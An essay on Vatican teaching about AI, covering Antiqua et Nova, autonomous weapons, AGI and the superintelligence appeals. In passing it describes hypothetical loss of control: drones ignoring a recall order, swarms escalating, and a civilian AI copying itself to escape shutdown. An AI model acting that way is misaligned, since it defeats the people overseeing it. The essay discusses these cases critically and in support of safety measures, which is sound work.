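Suppose a hospital uses software that recommends drug doses, and a six-year-old girl receives an adult dose. The developers had trained the software almost entirely on adults' records, and the supplier had sold it as suitable for all patients. The hospital's managers then stopped paying a pharmacist to check the doses, and the doctor, who had a minute for each patient, clicked "accept". Under the dicasteries' rule, each of them is accountable for their part, and none of them can blame the software instead.

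Antiqua et Nova is stricter still about healthcare, where it says decisions about treatment must always stay with a human being. The hospital obeyed this on paper, because the doctor clicked to approve. But she had neither the time nor the information to disagree, so her approval mainly gave the hospital somebody to blame. The document also describes responsibility as care for others, not only as accounting for results. A hospital that cared for the girl would have kept the pharmacist and given the doctor more than a minute.

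The rule does not settle how to divide the blame, and the reasoning behind it has a gap. Even if the machine is not responsible, it does not follow that some human being is, just as nobody is to blame for an earthquake. Antiqua et Nova closes most of the gap by holding that people who delegate a task to AI and follow its results are responsible for the power they have delegated. The hospital's managers may not have foreseen this particular error, but they could foresee that software would sometimes be wrong, and they freely chose to remove the check. Where every reasonable precaution has failed, nobody is to blame in the ordinary sense, although somebody still has to compensate the family and prevent a recurrence.

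The dicasteries are less convincing when they write that AI systems ultimately pursue goals that humans have assigned to them. Training can leave a system with aims that nobody chose, and in the same paragraph they admit that people's control over AI may diminish. Some readers have drawn too much comfort from the note. Kowalczyk quotes Józef Kloch, a Polish commentator, as saying that people who misuse AI are dangerous but AI itself is not, because it has no intentions. But things without intentions, such as forest fires, can also be dangerous. Denying that machines are moral agents helps people decide whom to hold responsible, but it doesn't help them judge how much harm a machine can do.

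### The functionalist objection

Functionalists hold that a thought is defined by its causes, its effects and its connections with other mental states. A machine organised in the right way would therefore think, whatever it was made of. Antiqua et Nova rejects functionalism in a footnote for reducing the mind to its functions and assuming that mathematics can capture them all. It adds, without argument, that even an AGI that appeared truly intelligent would remain merely functional.

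Two philosophers, a linguist and a computer scientist argued the opposite in *Nature*. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) answered that it does. They define general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. In passages quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they argue that people infer understanding in others from conversation and problem-solving, without looking inside their heads, and that the same evidence should count for machines. Erika Johnson's summary for the University of California describes three tiers of evidence. The first is adequate conversation, the second includes olympiad gold medals and doctoral-level problem-solving in several fields, and the third is revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. Chen and colleagues thought that AI had already reached the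 first two.

They also argue against the idea that intelligence needs a body, pointing out that Stephen Hawking interacted with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech and was no less intelligent for it. This misses the dicasteries' point. Hawking had a childhood, an illness and a family, and the note contains no claim that intelligence depends on moving one's limbs. Their other example, an alien who communicates only by radio, is a stronger objection, since most people would call it intelligent without asking about its body. But a Thomist who believes that angels are intelligent without bodies should be able to accept that the alien is intelligent too.

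The American Thomist Edward Feser (2026) replied within days in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*. He objects that defining intelligence by tasks does not distinguish it from a good imitation, just as defining gold as "yellow metal" does not distinguish it from pyrite. For him, intelligence is the ability to form abstract concepts, combine them into propositions and reason from one proposition to another. Skill in mathematics or language follows from that ability but is not identical to it. He compares AI to a stage magician, whose audience knows that even a very good trick isn't magic because it is done by sleight of hand. Computers, he argues, respond only to the physical properties of symbols, not to their meanings.

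Feser's point about definitions is fair, but his comparison with magic assumes what he needs to prove. We know that sleight of hand cannot produce magic, but we have no comparable knowledge of what can produce understanding. Neurons, too, respond only to physical properties. The answer in Feser's tradition is that the brain does not do the understanding by itself. His reply, like the note, therefore ultimately depends on an immaterial intellect, and it will not persuade a functionalist who doubts that there is one.

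The philosopher Tim Maudlin gives a better reply for this purpose in the comments at Daily Nous. He imagines a table large enough to pair every possible question with a sensible answer. A machine that looked up answers in it would behave exactly like an intelligent person, but the only intelligence would belong to whoever filled in the table. Identical behaviour therefore does not prove intelligence, and it matters how a system arrives at its answers. Maudlin adds that people who judge fruit by how it looks should be more careful once they know that a shop also sells wax apples.

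This argument supports the Vatican's claim that performance and intelligence are different, and accepting it doesn't require belief in a soul. It does not show that today's systems lack intelligence. They are not look-up tables, which would have to be larger than the visible universe. Maudlin says today's systems prove that an unintelligent system can be much smaller than that, but he assumes they are unintelligent. Functionalists can no longer claim that behaviour settles whether a system is intelligent, though the Church still needs an argument that machines could never understand.

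### Machines that prove theorems

In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science, and a computer checked the proof. This is original mathematics at the highest level by any ordinary standard, and it makes parts of the note look dated. The Vatican departments had written that most AI systems relied on statistical inference instead of logical deduction. They had also described existing systems as "narrow" and listed surprising insights among the strengths of human intelligence.

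In *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI*, the art scholar Tanya Klowden and the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) had warned against defending human uniqueness with such lists. They recall that people treated chess as a good measure of intelligence until machines won at it, and then largely dropped the test. If defenders of the human mind keep retreating to whatever AI cannot do yet, they end up with a "god of the gaps" argument, like believers who invoke God only where science has no explanation yet. The pace of change supports their warning, since in March Klowden and Tao themselves still thought that a fully autonomous AI could not resolve deep conjectures.

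The central argument of Antiqua et Nova does not depend on any task that machines will never perform. Antiqua et Nova allows for an AGI that appears truly intelligent and denies that the appearance would change anything. A new theorem proved by AI, however deep, is still a performance, so it refutes particular sentences in the note about what AI could do in early 2025 but does not affect the distinction between a function and a faculty.

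Mathematicians have noticed a distinction much like Aquinas's in their own work. Klowden and Tao observe that AI is separating the ability to prove a theorem from the reasoning that people need to discover and understand a proof. Human proofs usually show which step is crucial and whether the method might work elsewhere. Experienced readers sense this almost as a smell. A system trained only for formal correctness could produce "odorless" proofs, which pass every check but teach readers little. Five days before OpenAI's announcement, Tao described in a post how a company might solve Navier–Stokes by conducting the whole search in private, and so add almost nothing to mathematics. eChai's *The Navier-Stokes Week AI* (2026) reproduces the post.

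These examples support the view that having a proof is different from understanding it. But they only show that the readers lacked understanding. The system that found the proof may have understood it perfectly well and not explained it. Klowden and Tao suggest testing whether the author of a proof can coherently explain and defend the thinking that led to it. They also ask what people should say if AI passes that test too.

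Thomists must then either treat good explanations as evidence of understanding, and risk losing the argument, or maintain that no performance would ever count. Nothing a machine does could refute the second position, but anyone who holds it cannot cite a machine's failures as evidence that it lacks understanding. Feser takes this position, yet he cites the slips of chatbots as signs that they do not understand what they produce. One of his readers asked whether there is anything a computer will never be able to do because it lacks intelligence. If there is nothing, the dispute is entirely about what a machine is, and engineers can learn nothing from it about what machines will do.

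### The worry about disabled people

*Antiqua et Nova* explains human intelligence largely by listing what people have and machines lack: a lived history, empathy, moral discernment, and the search for truth. If these traits make human intelligence precious, people without them might seem to matter less. A baby who dies an hour after birth has almost no history, and a man with a profound intellectual disability may never ask why things are as they are.

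The dicasteries saw this danger in the opposing view, arguing that people who treat AI and human intelligence as equivalent slip into valuing human beings for the work they can do. The argument has some merit. AI now outperforms most people on many tests, so a society that ranked minds by performance would have to place most of its citizens below software, and disabled people below nearly everyone.

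However, a broader account of intelligence still describes people by their abilities, and someone who values empathy more than arithmetic can still look down on people who have little empathy. The doctrine of creation in God's image, which the dicasteries restate in the same paragraph, protects those people. An Anglican essay in the newsletter cadoyle calls the note a philosophical critique rather than a fully developed theological account of the human being. That criticism is useful here because the dicasteries give the doctrine that protects people far less space than they give intelligence.

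Without the theology, the Church can still use the argument from human nature that it already applies to the unconscious patient. Feser relies on a version of this argument when he writes that brain damage can block abilities that flow from intelligence, such as language. A reader objected that brain damage can also prevent someone from forming concepts, which Feser considers the essence of intelligence rather than an effect of it. To answer this objection, Feser would have to define that essence as something more basic, which exists even if the person never forms a concept.

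The Church is therefore safest when it separates the question of what gives a human being worth from the question of how human intelligence differs from AI. Only the second is about abilities and how people come to have them. The dicasteries mostly keep the questions separate, but they blur them when they warn that using the word "intelligence" for AI risks overlooking what is most precious in the human person.

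### If AI does understand

If an AI system grasped what words mean and why a proof works, it would understand in a modest sense, whether or not it had any experience of doing so. The statement that AI can perform tasks but not think would then be false. Aquinas's argument would also face a serious objection, since a material thing would have grasped something universal. Thomists could save the argument by supposing that God had given the machine an immaterial intellect, an idea that some of Feser's readers discuss, but few Thomists are likely to want to.

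Other conclusions would need only small changes if an AI system could understand. It would still have had no infancy, and it would not face death as people do. It would therefore be a different kind of intelligence, not an artificial version of the human kind, which is most of what the Vatican departments wanted to establish. Their rule against passing AI off as a person would also still apply, because it concerns honesty. A widower who believes the software he writes to is a woman has been deceived, even if it understands his letters.

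The denial of moral agency is less secure, though it would not fail immediately. Understanding what a promise is is not the same as being free to keep or break one, or having a conscience about it. Anyone who wanted to call the machine a moral agent would have to show that it also had freedom and a conscience. But the dicasteries could no longer dismiss the idea just by pointing out that machines only calculate. They would need an account of freedom that explained why people have it and the machine does not.

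Human dignity would lose nothing, because it never depended on machines being unintelligent. Catholics who fear each new theorem as a threat to it have misunderstood their own doctrine. At most, they might one day have to ask whether human beings are the only creatures on earth with this kind of dignity.

The rule about responsibility would be the least affected if machines could understand. If a hospital's software understood medicine as well as a junior doctor does, the managers would be no less responsible for its work and would still have to supervise it, since hospitals already answer for their junior doctors. But a supervisor normally knows more than a junior doctor, and Antiqua et Nova raises only in passing the question of what to do when the machine knows more than its supervisor.

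## Autonomous weapons, human survival and AGI in Vatican texts, 2023 to 2025

The Church's teaching on AI first addressed catastrophe in the context of war. Popes had warned for decades that modern weapons could destroy humanity, so Francis and his departments already had arguments to apply to machines that kill on a huge scale. They had no comparable arguments about machines that escape their makers' control in peacetime.

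In March 2023, Francis spoke to the Minerva Dialogues, an annual meeting in Rome where scientists, engineers, business leaders and philosophers discuss digital technology with Church officials and theologians. In *Audience with participants in the “Minerva Dialogues” meeting*, Francis (2023) asked them to make the dignity of every man and woman the key criterion for judging new technologies. He worried about inequality and about algorithms that judge people from data, often collected without their knowledge. He argued that data alone cannot measure a person's fundamental value, and that nobody should use a person's past to deny them the chance to change. The speech did not discuss weapons or human survival, but software that picks out human targets also judges people from data, and those it misjudges have no chance to appeal.

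### From oversight to a ban

Nine months later, Francis turned to war in his message for the World Day of Peace, *Artificial Intelligence and Peace* (Francis, 2023). He wrote that science has given people many new options, including some that may pose a "risk to our survival". He did not blame AI in particular. In a note, he cites a passage in *Laudato Si'* about nuclear energy, biotechnology and computing, where he asks who holds so much power and whether they will use it well. When he later writes about losing control, he means that people who try to control everything through technology risk losing control over themselves. He thought humans would continue to determine, or at least enable, the purposes of machines.

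The message took a fairly cautious position on weapons. Francis observed that remote control had already made military operations colder, because those who carry them out perceive less of the devastation and feel less responsible for it. Autonomous weapons worried him more, since a machine can never be morally responsible. He also feared that terrorists might get hold of sophisticated weapons. Yet he asked for "adequate, meaningful and consistent human oversight" of weapon systems rather than a ban. He separately urged states to adopt a binding treaty on AI in all its forms, without specifying what it should forbid.

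Francis went further in June 2024, when he became the first pope to address a G7 summit. In *Participation of the Holy Father Francis in the G7 at Borgo Egnazia* (Francis, 2024), he distinguished choosing from deciding, a distinction the dicasteries later quoted in *Antiqua et Nova*. A machine chooses when it selects one of several possibilities by fixed criteria or statistical inference. Human beings can also decide, which he described as the more strategic part of a choice. Deciding requires practical evaluation and the wisdom to judge well in a particular case, which Greek philosophers called *phronesis*.

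Francis gave the example of software that helps judges decide whether a prisoner may serve a sentence at home. It predicts reoffending from data such as the type of offence, behaviour in prison, ethnic origin and credit rating, so an unpaid parking fine from years ago may count against the prisoner. Francis objected that people keep developing and can surprise us, which a machine cannot take into account.

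The distinction is sharper in war. Suppose a drone is patrolling a road at night. Its software calculates a 91% probability that a man carrying a long metal object is a fighter with a rocket launcher, and an officer has set it to fire above 90%. In Francis's terms, the drone has chosen a target, whereas a soldier watching the same images could decide whether to fire. She might notice that the man is walking towards a broken irrigation pump, or judge that removing one fighter from the battle does not justify an explosion beside a village.

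The officer who set the threshold did make a decision about a class of cases, which matters for assigning blame, but nobody decided about this man in particular. Francis's complaint at the Minerva Dialogues applies fully here, because all that anyone considered before killing him was a set of data.

A harder objection comes from the roboticist Ronald Arkin, who has long argued that machines could eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, since they feel neither fear nor anger. If he is right, a ban could lead to more civilian deaths. Francis's principle does not depend on error rates, so better software would not satisfy him, but his defenders have to admit that possibility. Maritain accepted a similar loss when he refused to doom a prisoner in a drug trial that could save thousands. The comparison is imperfect because Maritain's prisoner was never a legitimate target, whereas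 the Church has traditionally allowed soldiers to kill enemy fighters in a just war. The wrong in the drone's case has to lie in how the man came to die, which is harder to weigh against lives saved.

Francis concluded, "No machine should ever choose to take the life of a human being." He had just described choosing as something machines can do, and as a lesser act than deciding. His rule therefore covers a weapon that merely sorts targets and fires, and applying it doesn't require settling whether a machine can truly decide. He wanted governments to reconsider the development of lethal autonomous weapons and ultimately to ban their use, beginning with more human control.

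He then said that neither users nor programmers would fully control whether advanced AI was put to good use, and that he expected AI programs to communicate directly with one another before long to improve their performance. This is the closest he came in these speeches to describing a loss of control. It is in tension with his earlier statement in the speech that AI is above all a tool whose benefit or harm depends on its use. He tried to reconcile the two by calling AI a tool of its own kind, which can make choices independently of the person using it. But he drew no practical conclusion about design or testing, and went on to say that complex tools will shape people's lives even more than the knife did.

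### The "existential risk" passage

Seven months after the G7 speech, the two Vatican dicasteries quoted Francis's rule in *Antiqua et Nova* and warned that it is a small step from machines that kill autonomously with precision to machines capable of large-scale destruction. Some AI researchers feared that such technology posed an "existential risk" because it could act in ways that threaten the survival of whole regions or of humanity itself. The dicasteries thought this danger demanded serious attention.

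The dicasteries put "existential risk" in quotation marks but gave no reference for it, although they gave one for each of the two other quotations in the paragraph. The term comes from outside the Church. In a 2002 paper, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it as a risk that would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. The destruction of one region does not meet that definition, because the rest of humanity could recover. The dicasteries may have had the Second Vatican Council in mind when they widened the term. A sentence later they quote section 80 of *Gaudium et Spes*, in which the bishops condemned acts of war aimed at the indiscriminate destruction of entire cities or extensive areas with their inhabitants.

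The "small step" argument resembles one that the computer scientist Stuart Russell had made for years. A rifle needs a soldier to fire it, so an army that wants to kill a million people needs a great many soldiers. But a few people could launch a hundred thousand weapons at once if the weapons found their own targets. In Russell's argument people do the killing, whereas Bostrom, when he wrote about AI, mainly feared a system, not necessarily a weapon, that pursues its own goals against human interests. The dicasteries seem to have combined the two concerns in one sentence, which leaves the cause of the catastrophe unclear.

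The sentence suggests that the machine is the cause, because the technology has the potential "to act", but nearly all the surrounding text is about people. In an earlier paragraph, the dicasteries argued that autonomous weapons make wars easier to start and so undermine the principle that war must be a last resort. They feared an arms race that would multiply weapons well beyond human oversight. They then linked the existential danger to an older worry, quoting Francis's encyclical *Fratelli Tutti* on technologies that give war an "uncontrollable destructive power" over civilians. Francis was writing there about nuclear, chemical and biological weapons as well as newer technologies. Nobody can control where the fallout from a nuclear bomb drifts, even though the bomb does not act independently of the person who drops it.

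A general with 50,000 armed drones above a city might order them to kill every man of military age, and they might do it. If the other side also had a swarm, the two swarms might respond to each other so quickly that a skirmish became a massacre before any commander could intervene. Or the general might order the drones home, but their software might mistake the order for an enemy trick and keep firing. The passage clearly covers the first case. Its warning about oversight and an arms race applies to the second, and only the verb "act" covers the third. The passage therefore includes both human use of weapons and weapons acting beyond control, but the dicasteries developed only human use in any detail.

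A ban would prevent all three massacres if every army obeyed it, because it would remove the drones. This is a strength of Francis's rule, since governments could adopt it without agreeing on which danger was most likely. But the rule would not affect a civilian AI system, such as one that copies itself to other machines to escape a shutdown. The existential-risk passage is about weapons, so it gives that system's engineers no guidance.

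Antiqua et Nova also ranks misuse by malicious people above AI's theoretical risks, on the grounds that AI's future capabilities are unpredictable while humanity's past actions give clear warnings. History is good evidence that people will abuse new weapons, but poor evidence about machines that have never existed. Anyone who ranks dangers by precedent will put an unprecedented one last, however likely it is. Unpredictable capabilities are also a reason for more caution, because developers cannot set a safe limit for something they cannot foresee.

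The practical advice that follows is mostly about military use. The dicasteries wanted a clear stand against every application of technology that inherently threatens human life and dignity, and the highest ethical scrutiny for AI in armaments. They left others to decide what an inspector should look for. An inspector examining the drones above the city would at least want to know whether a recall order works when communications are jammed, and how many drones one person can launch.

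### AGI as an idol

The dicasteries return to powerful AI in the note's section on humanity's relationship with God, where they describe artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a hypothetical form of AI that would match or surpass human intelligence. Some scientists and futurists expect unimaginable advances from it, and near the start of the note the dicasteries mention hopes that it might help people live far longer. They object to what people might want from AGI, but they never argue that engineers cannot build it.

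*Antiqua et Nova* argues that as society loses touch with God, some people turn to AI for the meaning and fulfilment that only communion with God can truly give. The Bible calls it idolatry to put something people have made in God's place, as the Israelites did with the golden calf. AI may be more seductive than older idols because it can speak, or at least seem to, whereas the psalmist mocked statues that have mouths but cannot speak. Yet human beings designed AI, trained it on their own work and keep it running with their labour. People who look up to it as something greater than themselves are therefore indirectly worshipping humanity, and they become enslaved to what they have made.

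The charge of idolatry addresses a religious attitude, not a technical possibility. It would be fair if people treated a system far short of AGI as an oracle, for example by asking a chatbot whom to marry and obeying the answer. It would not apply if a laboratory built AGI and nobody worshipped it. Because the charge would be equally true whether AGI arrived next year or never, it does not help in judging how likely AGI is or how dangerous it would be.

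The biblical comparison of AI to idols could even mislead readers about AI's danger. The prophet Jeremiah told the Israelites not to fear idols, because idols can do no harm. The dicasteries noticed that AI, unlike an idol, can speak, but they did not consider that it can also act, for example by moving money or running a power station. They cite the Book of Wisdom for the view that a man is better than the objects he worships, because he has life and they do not. This passage is about worth, and a machine of lesser worth than its makers might still be able to overpower them.

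The dicasteries come close to this problem in the same passage, when they write that humanity is increasingly ceding control of the world's resources to machines. Humanity could lose control this way without any weapons or rebellion. A government might let AI set interest rates, then plan the electricity grid, then allocate water, each time because the AI did the job better. After twenty years, nobody might know how to take the work back. But the dicasteries move on at once to the search for meaning, and by slavery they mean dependence on what people have made, not subjection to a machine with aims of its own.

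The criticism of false hope can still matter for safety. Suppose the head of an AI company believes that AGI will end disease and poverty, and a colleague asks for six months of extra tests. The chief executive refuses, because every month of delay seems to mean millions of deaths that AGI would have prevented. When people expect something close to salvation from a technology, almost any risk can look acceptable, and the Church has long experience of promises used to justify present sacrifices. The dicasteries do not make this argument, but it follows naturally from theirs. The chief executive's fault is refusing to let any evidence of danger count. The argument should not become an accusation against everyone who hopes AI will cure diseases, a hope that the note itself allows.

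The note gives four paragraphs to the hope placed in AI and why it is misplaced, but only half a sentence, near the start, to the fear that AGI could eclipse the human person. Apart from the passage on weapons, it does not return to that fear. Its warning against worshipping AI does not answer people who fear AGI, since they can hardly be said to worship it.

### The Holy See in the weapons talks

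The Church has had a negotiating position on autonomous weapons for years, but not on AGI. The Holy See, the legal body through which the Vatican conducts diplomacy, is a party to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its diplomats raised the issue of autonomous weapons before the popes' own texts on AI did. In *Statement by H.E. Archbishop Silvano M. Tomasi*, Tomasi (2013) told the treaty's members that lethal autonomous weapons raised grave ethical concerns. He was most concerned that pre-programmed systems cannot make moral judgements about life and death.

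By 2021 most states wanted legal limits on autonomous weapons, but Vatican News' *Holy See urges international agreement on killer robots* (2021) reports resistance from the United States, Britain and Russia. In August 2024 Archbishop Ettore Balestrero asked for a binding instrument and an immediate moratorium on developing and using the weapons until it exists, according to National Catholic Register's *Vatican Again Calls for a Moratorium on Killer Robots*. This was stricter than Francis's appeal to the G7 two months earlier, which asked for a ban on use but only a reconsideration of development. The Holy See Mission (2025) again supported a moratorium in New York and warned that states were rapidly integrating AI into nuclear weapon systems.

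The treaty's members met for their seventh review conference in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026. In August, the UN secretary-general and the president of the Red Cross had said that machines autonomously targeting humans was a moral red line that the world was close to crossing. Silverman (2026), in *Pope Leo says AI ‘must be disarmed’ ahead of weapons talks*, reports that Leo XIV urged governments on 30 October to move towards a ban. He also said that a reliable system that serves people is worth more than an exceptionally powerful one whose consequences nobody can adequately foresee or control. That standard applies to more than weapons. His encyclical had already set out criteria for using AI in war.

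In a working paper submitted to the conference, the Holy See again asked for a moratorium, with a specific prohibition on weapons that target human beings or that can be expected to cause accidental deaths. InfoVaticana's *La Santa Sede pide en Ginebra prohibir las armas autónomas* (2026) adds that a binding treaty would regulate the remaining systems. The drone on the road would therefore be illegal, but a ship's gun that automatically shoots down incoming missiles over open water might remain legal. The working paper also revived a 2021 proposal by Vatican diplomats for an international organisation to supervise AI development.

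The Holy See's main argument was that the law of war cannot work without human virtues. Attackers must distinguish fighters from civilians, and they must not cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage. The argument is stronger for the second duty. Recognising a uniform is a classification task, which software may do well, but no formula sets the value of a bridge against the lives of the family living under it. The Holy See had also maintained, for example in its Mission's *Statement at the opening of Working Group II on Emerging Technologies*, that autonomous weapons can never be responsible subjects capable of obeying humanitarian law. Most states have agreed to ban anti-personnel mines, which also kill without anyone deciding about the victim. That ban offers one reply to the objection that no weapon obeys the law, since the law binds the people who use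 it.

The diplomats also described a mechanism that *Antiqua et Nova* had left out. Catholic Culture's *Holy See articulates position on lethal autonomous weapons systems* quotes their warning that unforeseen interactions between the algorithms of opposing sides could set off "a rapid and uncontrollable escalation". This could happen in a battle between two swarms, even if both systems worked exactly as designed and neither government wanted a war. Human beings would still be responsible for having deployed the systems, but nobody could stop them during the escalation. Of the Vatican's statements on weapons, this one comes closest to explaining how people could lose control.

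*Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reproduces two differing accounts of the outcome. Switzerland's foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, welcomed a mandate to start drafting an instrument on the use of these weapons as a significant step forward. Swissinfo reported that nearly 100 countries had favoured negotiating a binding ban, but that the United States and others had opposed a mandate to negotiate one. Both accounts can be true, because states can draft a text before they agree whether it will be binding. *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (CNA, 2026) confirms that the states left this question open, and attributes the weak result to opposition from large arms producers such as the United States and Russia.

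The convention works by consensus, so a few governments can block an agreement that all the others want. Stanciuc (2026), in *You cannot hold a machine accountable*, reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations and that the 128 member countries will continue talks until 2028. The Holy See obtained neither its moratorium nor a commitment to a binding treaty, and states can keep developing the weapons in the meantime.

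## Leo XIV's first year and the appeals of AI scientists, May 2025 to spring 2026

Leo XIV linked his pontificate to AI two days after his election, when he explained his choice of name to the cardinals. His main reason, in *Meeting with the College of Cardinals* (2025), was that Leo XIII had addressed the social question during the first great industrial revolution. Leo XIV said the Church now faced another industrial revolution, along with developments in AI that posed new challenges for "human dignity, justice and labour".

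Francis had spoken about AI mostly in connection with unfair algorithms and war. Leo XIV's comparison with 1891 drew attention to work and ownership. Leo XIII could tell factory owners and workers what they owed each other, and a pope can do much the same for a warehouse company and the pickers it replaces. The comparison is less helpful for loss of control, since nobody in 1891 had to worry about whether people could keep control of the looms. It also suggests a period of hardship that ends in reform, but some catastrophes would leave nobody to carry out the reforms.

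### Children, designers and artificial friends

In June 2025 Leo wrote to a Rome conference on AI and corporate governance. His *Message of the Holy Father to participants in the Second Annual Conference* (2025) repeated Francis's description of AI as "above all else a tool" and added that tools draw much of their ethical force from the intentions of the people who use them. The new element was his concern about young people's intellectual and neurological development. He wanted older generations to help them make truth part of their moral lives. His remark about intentions does not explain this kind of harm, which can occur when nobody means any. If a sixteen-year-old has to write about whether Antigone was right to bury her brother, a chatbot can write a fair and accurate essay for her, but then she has not had to make up her own mind.

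The next month Cardinal Pietro Parolin, the Vatican's secretary of state, wrote on Leo's behalf to a UN summit in Geneva. In *Message of the Holy Father, signed by the Cardinal Secretary of State*, Parolin (2025) observed that AI was becoming able to adapt autonomously to many situations. He gave this as a reason to consider which duties and regulations were needed, and encouraged coordinated local and global governance. But something that adapts by itself does not fit easily into the category of a tool. Francis had faced the same difficulty at the G7, and Leo's early messages do not resolve it.

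In November Leo turned from the people who use AI to those who design it. In his *Message of the Holy Father to participants in the “Builders AI Forum”* (2025), he told the participants, who develop AI products for the Church's mission, that invention can be a way of taking part in God's creation and that "every design choice expresses a vision of humanity". For example, the designers of a homework program decide whether it gives the answer or asks the pupil what she would try next, before any pupil or teacher has used it well or badly. This account of responsibility is better than the one in June, though it still leaves out behaviour that a system learns in training and that nobody chose.

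A few days later, in his *Message of the Holy Father Leo XIV to participants* (2025), Leo wrote to a congress on AI and medicine that people now treat machines as interlocutors and so become "almost an extension of them", which reverses the usual view of a tool as an extension of its user. He also warned that today's instruments could do more damage than those of the past if they served "antihuman ideologies". He had in mind very large-scale harm caused by people with an ideology.

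On 13 November, Leo said that children are especially vulnerable to algorithms that influence their decisions and preferences (Vatican, *Audience with participants in the Conference “The Dignity of Children and Adolescents”*, 2025). The defence companies often give for a product, that people choose to use it, is weak when the user is nine years old and the product helped to form her tastes. Leo asked governments to update data protection laws, but he thought policies would achieve little without daily teaching by adults who are themselves trained and supported.

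In December, Leo asked how people could make sure that AI served the common good and was not just used "to accumulate wealth and power", Catholic News Agency (2025) reports. Francis had objected that a machine cannot decide as a human being does. In his message for the World Day of Peace, also from December, Leo added a criticism of political and military leaders, who he said were shirking responsibility as they "delegated" decisions about life and death to machines (USCCB, *Pope urges people to protect, cultivate even smallest signs of peace, hope*).

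Leo XIV's most original text of the period was his message for World Communications Day, *Preserving Human Voices and Faces* (Leo XIV, 2026), dated 24 January 2026. It begins with two ancient words for a person. The Greek word means "face", and he derives the Latin one from a verb meaning "to sound through", although that etymology is doubtful. He argues that people meet one another through faces and voices, so machines that simulate them intrude on human relationships as well as spreading false information. He calls chatbots "excessively 'affectionate'" and fears that they can become "hidden architects of our emotional states". On this view, a chatbot could wrong a lonely man without telling him anything false about the world, because its affection is a pretence.

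Leo also thought that people who replace friends with systems that catalogue their thoughts build "a world of mirrors" around themselves and no longer meet anyone different enough to learn from. Mounier had said something similar about how people come to know themselves through others, but the message's only note is to Gregory of Nyssa, a fourth-century bishop. Leo wanted clear labels on AI-generated content and regulation to protect people from forming emotional attachments to chatbots, but he did not say what such regulation would forbid. It could stop a company from programming a chatbot to say that it misses its user, but it could hardly stop users from becoming attached.

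In the same message Leo wrote that the central question is what people can achieve, not what machines can or will be able to do. This emphasis is reasonable for friendship, since a more fluent chatbot would still not be a friend. It should be reversed for loss of control, because the size of the danger depends on what machines will be able to do. He also described the task as "not to stop digital innovation, but rather to guide it", although four months earlier a group of scientists had asked him to help stop one kind of innovation, at least for a time.

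### The appeal from the fraternity meeting

The AI working group met in Rome on 12 and 13 September 2025 during the third World Meeting on Human Fraternity, which Religion News Service's *Pope Leo urges 'covenant of humanity'* (2025) describes as Vatican-sponsored. St Peter's Basilica and three Catholic or allied bodies organised the meeting, according to Leo's *Address of the Holy Father Leo XIV to the participants* (2025). A member of the group recalls in LeggeZero's *Our Appeal for the Future of AI (and Humans)* (2025) that its work had begun several weeks before. While this member was in the Vatican, a young researcher was on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's offices in London, demanding a moratorium on the most advanced AI systems.

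The participants had differing fears about AI, so their appeal covers both superintelligence and the treatment of the workers who prepare data for AI. Trinity College Dublin's *Dr Abeba Birhane joins world leaders at AI summit at the Vatican* (2025) names Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the neural networks behind today's AI, along with Stuart Russell, the physicist Max Tegmark, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and Birhane herself, who directs a laboratory on AI accountability. A reposted copy of the appeal, *Our global appeal for peaceful human coexistence and shared responsibility*, lists Benanti first among the drafters.

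The group called itself an independent roundtable and addressed *Fraternity in the age of AI* to Leo XIV, to all global leaders and to people of good will. The appeal's principles begin with human life and dignity and require that AI be "a tool, not an authority". Leo had described AI as a tool in June. The scientists demanded that it remain a tool, because they thought developers might soon build AI that was not. They considered it morally unacceptable to build uncontrollable systems and wanted the law to prohibit it.

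Their most far-reaching request was for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be done "safely and controllably" and the public has clearly consented. This works a little like the licensing of medicines. If a company wanted to train a system to take over its research, including the design of the system's successor, serious disagreement among scientists would be enough to keep it from starting, and a regulator would not have to prove that the plan was dangerous.

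It is hard to tell when the ban applies. The appeal describes superintelligence as agentic technology, meaning systems that act on their own, with the potential to surpass human intelligence. This could cover any agent that might outdo people at some demanding tasks, or only a machine that outdoes them at everything. The appeal also leaves open who would decide whether scientists agree. The binding treaty and independent enforcement institution it calls for could settle such questions.

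### Benanti and the superintelligence statement

Benanti, who had said in 2020 that AI would not lead to the apocalypse, also signed the Statement on Superintelligence that Tegmark's Future of Life Institute published on 22 October 2025. Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed it too. The statement is much shorter than the Rome appeal, but it calls for a prohibition with nearly the same two conditions for lifting it, scientific agreement and public support.

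Benanti set out his own reasons in an opinion article, *How the Catholic Church thinks about superintelligence*. He argues that AI must remain a tool and never become a master, and that rushing ahead without scientific consensus and public consent puts technological supremacy above human freedom. He also argues that human intelligence belongs to the soul, and that an algorithm probably cannot produce subjective experience. A reader replied that even if people have souls and machines do not, nobody knows exactly what souls do, so the difference puts no limit on what AI will be able to do. The reader is right, but this does not weaken the case for a ban, because a machine with no inner life could still escape its operators' control.

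Benanti writes that rights should belong "only to those capable of duties and moral reflection", which is hard to reconcile with Catholic doctrine. Taken literally, this would deny rights to newborns, whose dignity, according to the Church, does not depend on any ability. The Rome appeal rejects legal personhood for AI on the safer ground of accountability. If a system could be liable in its own name, the company that built it might avoid paying for the damage it caused.

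Benanti advises the Vatican, but his signature does not commit the Holy See, because an adviser's article has no authority of its own in the Church.

### Human limits in *Quo Vadis, Humanitas?*

A few months later, the International Theological Commission, a body of theologians who assist the Vatican's doctrinal office, also discussed AGI in *Quo Vadis, Humanitas?* (2026). The commission's members approved the text unanimously, and its president authorised publication on 9 February with Leo's approval. The text has more standing than Benanti's article, but it is theologians' work and not papal teaching.

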